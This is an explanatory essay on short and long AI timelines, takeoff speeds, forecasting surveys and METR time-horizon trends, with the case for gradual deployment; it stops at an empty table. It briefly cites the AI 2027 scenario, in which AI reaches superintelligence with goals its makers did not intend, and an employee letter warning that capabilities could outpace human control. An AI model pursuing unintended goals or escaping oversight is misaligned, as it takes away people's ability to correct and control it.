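# Short and Long Timelines to Transformative AI, and the Case for Gradual Deployment

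## The two questions: how soon, and how fast afterwards

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined milestone, usually the ability to do most human intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once they are near or at that milestone. Forecasters disagree about both, and almost any view of the date is compatible with almost any view of the speed.

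Both questions affect how AI companies should release their products. Gradual deployment means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each before the next arrives. OpenAI defended this strategy in a 2023 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who added that many at the company thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff would be the safest combination.

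### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The threshold varies by author. In the 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI meant "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while the company's charter sets the threshold at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect several more definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. Some surveys of researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person, while others use it for machines that outperform humans at every task. Top-expert-dominating AI is a stricter term still, for systems that match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive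 tasks.

These differences can outweigh everything else in a forecast. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares two predictions from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and forecasters with strong track records, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Without a definition from Benaich, nobody can tell whether the 23-year gap is a real disagreement or he had an easier target in mind.

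AGI may also have no clear arrival date, because AI abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 test that scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall, and systems of that generation had severe deficits in long-term memory.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its design. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He meant it to be more inclusive than AGI, so that a collection of narrower systems could qualify if their effects were large enough. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood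 it. Forecasters often measure transformative AI as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, so the rate would rise to about 30%, and the economy would double in under three years.

Superintelligence is AI whose cognitive abilities substantially exceed those of humans in virtually every domain.

A timeline for any of these is best given as a probability distribution. A median of 2040 means even odds of arrival before that year, but the chance of arrival before 2030 could still be small or sizeable. Forecasts also depend on which event the forecaster has in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its use in widely sold products, and its measurable effect on the economy or on security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be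 right.

### Training, internal use and release

Developers train a model by running a very large computation that adjusts it until it performs well on vast amounts of data. The total computing power used is called training compute. For leading models, it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by about 3,000 every five years.

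A trained model exists before the public can use it. In the meantime, the developer tests it and its own staff may use it for their work, which is called internal deployment. The model is released when outsiders get access, whether through a consumer product, a paid interface for programmers, or a download of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

The gap between when a model exists and when it is released matters because AI can now help build AI. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". A new capability is therefore likely to appear first inside the company that developed it, and may stay there for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons.

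### Takeoff speed

Slow takeoff usually means that going from human-level AI to far stronger systems takes years or more, while fast takeoff means it takes months or less. Older work used the words differently, which still causes confusion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months to years, and "fast" for minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Since world output now takes more than twenty years to double, even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

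The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of building a new AI system. Later assistants might do 2%, then 5%, then 50%. An AGI could by definition do all of it, faster than people can, and its developer could run millions of copies at once.

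Continuous progress, meaning progress without large sudden jumps, can still be very fast. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even in the fast-takeoff view, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise steeply but smoothly through the whole period.

### Four combinations

Altman's post put date and speed together in a two-by-two matrix. The table fills it in with invented dates.

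| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in the mid-2030s | AGI in 2028, superintelligence before the end of that year |
| Late arrival | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in the 2060s | AGI in 2050, superintelligence a few months later |

The best-known scenario with an early arrival and a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI progresses from agents to a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend by the end of 2027. Cotra describes a similar course starting in 2028, when AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. The feedback loop then yields vastly superhuman AI within months. Batteries, materials and spacecraft hardly improve during that time, so people outside the AI companies notice little. After that, technologies that would have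 taken human researchers centuries arrive in months, weeks or days.

Cotra keeps the same 2028 starting point for an early arrival with a slow takeoff, but in this scenario software alone cannot drive the loop. AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, such as chipmaking, and building that capacity takes time. Physical technology starts to speed up before the fully automated scientist exists, so the public gets some warning. Even in this slow scenario, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who worry little about extreme risks from AI expect something milder, in which automation speeds up research modestly or only keeps it from slowing down. Cotra does not count that as a takeoff.

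AGI could arrive late and still take off fast if work on it stopped for ten years while computers kept improving. A commenter in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI post, suggested that AGI could then probably run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. Small projects could build dangerous systems, and whoever resumed the work would have far more computing power than the first systems needed, a surplus called a compute overhang. Another participant pointed out that "AGI in ten years" could therefore mean either ten years of steady work or a ten-year halt followed by rapid development.

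For AGI to arrive late and then take off slowly, there would have to be obstacles at both stages. Current methods might be insufficient, delaying AGI until new ones are developed around mid-century. Superintelligence might then come a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight that AI cannot easily relieve. The economic effects could take longer still. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

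All four combinations are coherent, but date and speed may be correlated, with arguments for a link in each direction. Altman argues in his post that reaching AGI early makes a slow takeoff more likely, since less of an overhang would have built up. Cotra thinks that anyone who expects a slow takeoff should probably also expect AGI later, presumably because a weak feedback loop slows the approach to AGI too. The two claims are compatible, because Altman is describing what would follow if developers reached AGI sooner, while Cotra is describing what kind of world a slow takeoff would be evidence of.

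### From decades to years

In the mid-2010s, Cotra recalls, debates about extreme risks from AI were often about whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Cotra's own model, built in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, had a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. The community forecast on the prediction website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026, although its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers also moved earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had mostly predicted too little, while company leaders had predicted slightly too much. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and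 colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human team without AI. Some forecasts remain longer, such as the expert panel's median of 2050. But Cotra observes that even people who are relatively relaxed about the risks now often expect AGI within five or ten years, and that the deeper disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

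### Why release decisions depend on both answers

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained the company's practice by contrasting two pictures of progress. In the first, AGI comes as a single leap, so developers can learn little about it from today's systems and should treat each one with more caution than its apparent power warrants. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it at first held back for fear of misuse. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, so releasing the current system helps safety because developers learn from its real use how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post rewrote the history of GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported.

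The contrast also leaves out speed. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that the word "continuous" left OpenAI's expected pace unclear. Pace matters a great deal in practice. A developer that releases a new model every four months would have twelve rounds of experience to draw on during a four-year takeoff, but only one during a four-month takeoff, even if progress were smooth.

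If AGI is decades off, a developer loses little by delaying a model for a year, and legislatures and safety researchers have time to use what they learn from earlier models. If it is two years off, there will be few releases to learn from, and laws that take three years to pass will come too late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that short and long timelines call for different strategies, and that planners should weigh how much their efforts would achieve in each case as well as how likely each case is.

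Release decisions may also matter less in a fast takeoff, because the steepest gains could happen during internal deployment, and a careful schedule of public releases would not slow them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that their industry believes it could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that progress, slowing it without stopping it.

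Whether gradual deployment deserves the trust that OpenAI has placed in it comes down to three questions:

- When is AGI likely to arrive, and how fast will capabilities grow afterwards?
- Given the answers, is it wise to release ever stronger systems step by step?
- Do developers' written policies and actual releases match what they say in public?

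## What timeline forecasts predict, and how accurate they have been

Published forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to after 2100. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions.

### The milestones behind the dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts gave the 2050 median for AGI, uses one of the most detailed definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the system must be commercially available and meet thresholds of skill and cost in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against how professionals performed in 2025.

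AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence means AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones include physical work and concern what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it.

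The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines milestones by the choices an AI company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher extends this definition from programming to all research. Top-expert-dominating AI could automate all white-collar work.

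| Milestone | What the AI must outperform | Physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | A 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks, at up to five times the cost | No | 2050 (experts' median, if it happens before 2100) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers at every task, at lower cost | Yes | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers in every occupation, at lower cost | Yes | About 2110 (2023 survey) |
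| Superhuman AI researcher | The world's best human researchers working without AI | No | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

A forecaster can consistently give dates almost two decades apart for different AI milestones. Suppose she expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and high-level machine intelligence in 2045. She expects the AI researcher sooner because AI research happens on computers, experiments give quick feedback, and AI companies will pay very large sums for better researchers. High-level machine intelligence also requires machines that can do physical work, such as rewiring old houses and caring for frail patients, more cheaply than people can. She expects engineers to take until the late 2030s to design such robots and several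 more years to make them cheap. Newspapers could report that she thinks human-level AI is one year away or nearly 20 years away, depending on which milestone they mean by the term.

The 18-year gap between her two dates implies a view of takeoff speed. It would be hard to defend if she thought that superhuman researchers would produce superintelligence within months, and that superintelligence would quickly solve robotics.

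Definitions do not explain every difference between the forecasts, because forecasters also disagree about what will happen. Top-expert-dominating AI is in most respects a harder target than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's conditions on cost and commercial availability might account for a few years of delay, but hardly for a gap this large.

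### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys have produced mid-century dates for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. For the 2023 edition, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, according to its methods *FAQ*. It offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. About 15%, or 2,778 researchers, took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

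That date depends heavily on how AI Impacts worded the question. When it asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for even odds moved from 2047 to about 2110. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Perhaps respondents think of separate skills when they read "tasks" and of a person doing a whole job, such as a surgeon, when they read "occupations".

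AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer, asking some respondents for the year by which the milestone would have a given probability and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, these two apparently equivalent wordings produced medians two decades apart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. Respondents who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who named probabilities, the median was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

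Analysts then have to combine thousands of answers into one forecast. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then took the mean probability across all the curves for each year. A mean gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 1%, 10% and 70%, the mean is 27% but the median is 10%.

Adamczewski merged the same survey's questions about tasks and occupations and used medians. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better method, so 2073 is not a straightforward replacement for 2047. He is much more confident that analysts should show how far experts disagree, which a single headline year does not do. The middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging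 from 1% to 60%.

The sample may also be skewed. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts found a bias in the opposite direction. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

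### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, whereas LEAP follows the same people over three years. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. LEAP also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Experts gave a median year of 2050 if this happens, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

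News reports can easily omit the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The definition of AGI is also a little uncertain, because a footnote to the Institute's post describes it as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

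The same panel expects large effects sooner than its AGI date might suggest. LEAP asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare the social impact of technologies. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The combined 35% chance of level 9 or 10 is higher than the chance they gave AGI by about the same date. They may believe that AI can transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, or they may not have checked the two answers against each other.

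Another LEAP question caused a dispute. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match for actual progress. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. After critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out the error, the Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The AGI question does not have this flaw, because it asks for a probability directly.

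Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed far too much progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress. A co-author of the report replied that panelists were choosing the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

### How recent forecasts turned out

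Forecasts of AGI cannot be scored until AGI arrives or the predicted dates pass, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be scored. The table lists some of the forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026, including one he made for LEAP.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
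| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | By October 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters: not large | Not large |

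The forecast for mathematics comes from AI Impacts' most recent survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The question was about problems like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. In September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, AI appears to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's experts had been more open to the possibility but disagreed widely. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

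Forecasts of AI models' time horizons also quickly became outdated. This measure, from the independent evaluator METR, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. When LEAP's eighth survey wave opened, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

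*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar surprise. In January, Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The measurement was noisy because METR had few tasks that long, and the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

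Todd traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

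Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also allowed for much later dates.

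Company leaders erred in the same direction. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means by about 2030. That date is still ahead, but several of their industry's nearer predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists three misses for 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
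- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human.

The site deliberately selects the most attention-grabbing predictions and had settled only five by September 2026, so it is a poor guide to leaders' overall accuracy. Todd judges the leaders more favorably, finding that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

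### What short-term accuracy says about AGI dates

If forecasters who expect AGI soon were also better at predicting the next year's progress, that would be a reason to trust their AGI dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, could check this when it analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments during 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

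As a group, the forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. However, they underestimated progress on professional cybersecurity tasks by 20 percentage points. They were also less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

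Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. People with opposite views of AGI can agree about next year's scores, as Epoch AI explains. At the time, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of around 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that it was several decades away. Much of their disagreement was about how well a high benchmark score indicates that AI can do a whole job. RE-Bench problems, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. A forecaster could therefore predict every RE-Bench score correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AI research will be automated.

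Skill also transfers poorly between subjects. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar split in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions, including chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, largely held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly shape the course of AI, so a good record of predicting capabilities will be worth less. AI systems that make forecasts may have the same problem. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says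 researchers still need to learn how far that success extends to other kinds of questions.

Few forecasts that look five years or more ahead have reached their target dates, and their record is mixed. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's scenario were successful, though people remember the scenario partly because it did well. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall picture of progress "just right". Despite this earlier success, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI that could solve major open mathematics problems to arrive almost three decades later than it did.

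The recent underestimates are still a reason to expect AGI earlier than the later forecast dates. LEAP's experts underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow, and a panel that underestimates progress over eight months may well do the same over 25 years. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 since their first survey in 2025. But the misses on mathematics, coding and time horizons largely reflect one mistake, the expectation that the faster progress since 2024 would fade. They are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, and they do not show how long the faster trend will last.

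The accurate forecasts about GDP and employment do not favour short or long timelines either, because people with both views made the same prediction about the economy up to 2026. Todd, for example, thought in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

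## The arguments for and against arrival within a few years

Forecasters who expect AGI by about 2030 mostly reason from measurements of recent progress. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI's measured capabilities are rising steeply.
2. They will keep rising at a similar rate for several more years.
3. Skill on the tests carries over to real work.
4. Developers will solve whatever AI still cannot do within the same few years.

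AGI here usually means top-expert-dominating AI, though many of the calculations are for the easier milestone of an automated coder. The conclusion depends on all four premises, so a forecaster who gave each one an independent 80% chance would give the conclusion only about 41%. The premises are probably positively correlated to some extent, which raises that figure. A false premise also might delay AGI by only a few years.

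### Measured capabilities are rising steeply

The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

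P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under seven hours. If *b* is 0.5, the same model's 80% horizon would be under two hours.

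A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. It applies only to tasks like those in the test, so it does not mean that the model can do half of everything people do in 27 hours. The 80% figure needs particular care. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits that two numbers determine the whole curve, so getting better at long tasks can flatten the curve and lower a model's 80% horizon.

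In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate was seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

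Most of that speed-up came before 2026. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November estimate is slightly longer, but because the two sets of tasks differ, this is only weak evidence of a slowdown. Still, it does not support the idea that horizons were growing ever faster during 2026.

Critics have long complained that the leading models' scores depend on a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique of the measure, only 14 tasks once fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were training their models to do for commercial reasons. METR has since added many long tasks, and its January set had 228 tasks, 31 of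 which take people eight hours or more. Even so, Cotra found that models had nearly exhausted that set by March. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful attempts, and for some tasks that nobody completed, it uses an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. Plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

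A second measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows fast growth. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, so it does not depend on a single set of tasks. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend.

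The index's overall score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, with a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The index also has no score that corresponds to AGI, so it can help forecasters judge how fast AI is improving but not how far it is from AGI.

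### The trends will continue

Time horizons are easier to extrapolate, because a forecaster can name a length of task that would be enough. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H*/27) months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in 22 months, in October 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths and for METR's original doubling time.

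| Required 50% horizon | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | June 2032 |

In the table, the doubling time affects the dates more than the requirement does. At the faster rate, tripling the requirement from one year to three adds less than six months. Using the seven-month doubling time instead delays the date in the one-year row by 21 months. If the current horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, every date in the faster column would move by about four months.

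The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would need an *80%* horizon of one year. METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours, 9.3 doublings short. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-year horizon in early 2029.

All of these dates depend on two uncertain assumptions, that some finite horizon is enough and that growth stays exponential. Growth could speed up, because a model that can handle a one-year project may need few new skills to handle a three-year one. It could also slow down for lack of resources.

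Computing power is the clearest example of growth that may be hard to sustain. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year over a longer period. If both rates continued, the share of world capacity needed for one training run would roughly double every year. A hypothetical run that needed 3% today would need 96% after five years. The growth of training compute would have to slow well before then, because companies also need chips to serve their customers. Data centres also need electricity, and new power plants and grid connections often take years to build.

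Money also limits how fast AI companies can expand. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year. It was roughly $65 billion in September 2026, and two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to $6.5 trillion, more than Japan's economy produces in a year. Investors can fund expansion before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect it to arrive.

People with short timelines can accept these limits, because a forecast of AGI in 2028 needs only two more years of fast growth. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same chips. The limits matter much more to the chance that AGI arrives in the 2030s if it has not arrived by 2028. They also help explain why a forecaster can have an early median and still allow for very late dates. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October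 2070.

Another reason to expect a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies at first spent little on it compared with the rest of training, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, argued that this increase had caused the fast growth in time horizons, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The post still took the fast rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI. As of November 2026, METR's estimate was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though the predicted period runs through 2027.

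### How the AI Futures Model produces its dates

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate method. Its AI Futures Model projects "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The group estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the model calculates when a leading company will have it. The model also includes the feedback loop in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

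The hardest step is estimating how much effective compute is enough. The forecasters first used METR's time horizons but were unhappy with the method. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed about how much horizon growth would speed up, and different answers produced very different dates.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer the uplift method and illustrate it with a simple calculation from Kokotajlo's median estimates. He estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which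 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows well. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of about 4 times, which may be an overestimate. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, starting at 4 gives September 2027 and starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030.

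Time horizons, uplift and revenue led to similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

The table shows how the medians of two of the authors changed during 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Lifland: automated coder | Main change |
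|---|---|---|---|
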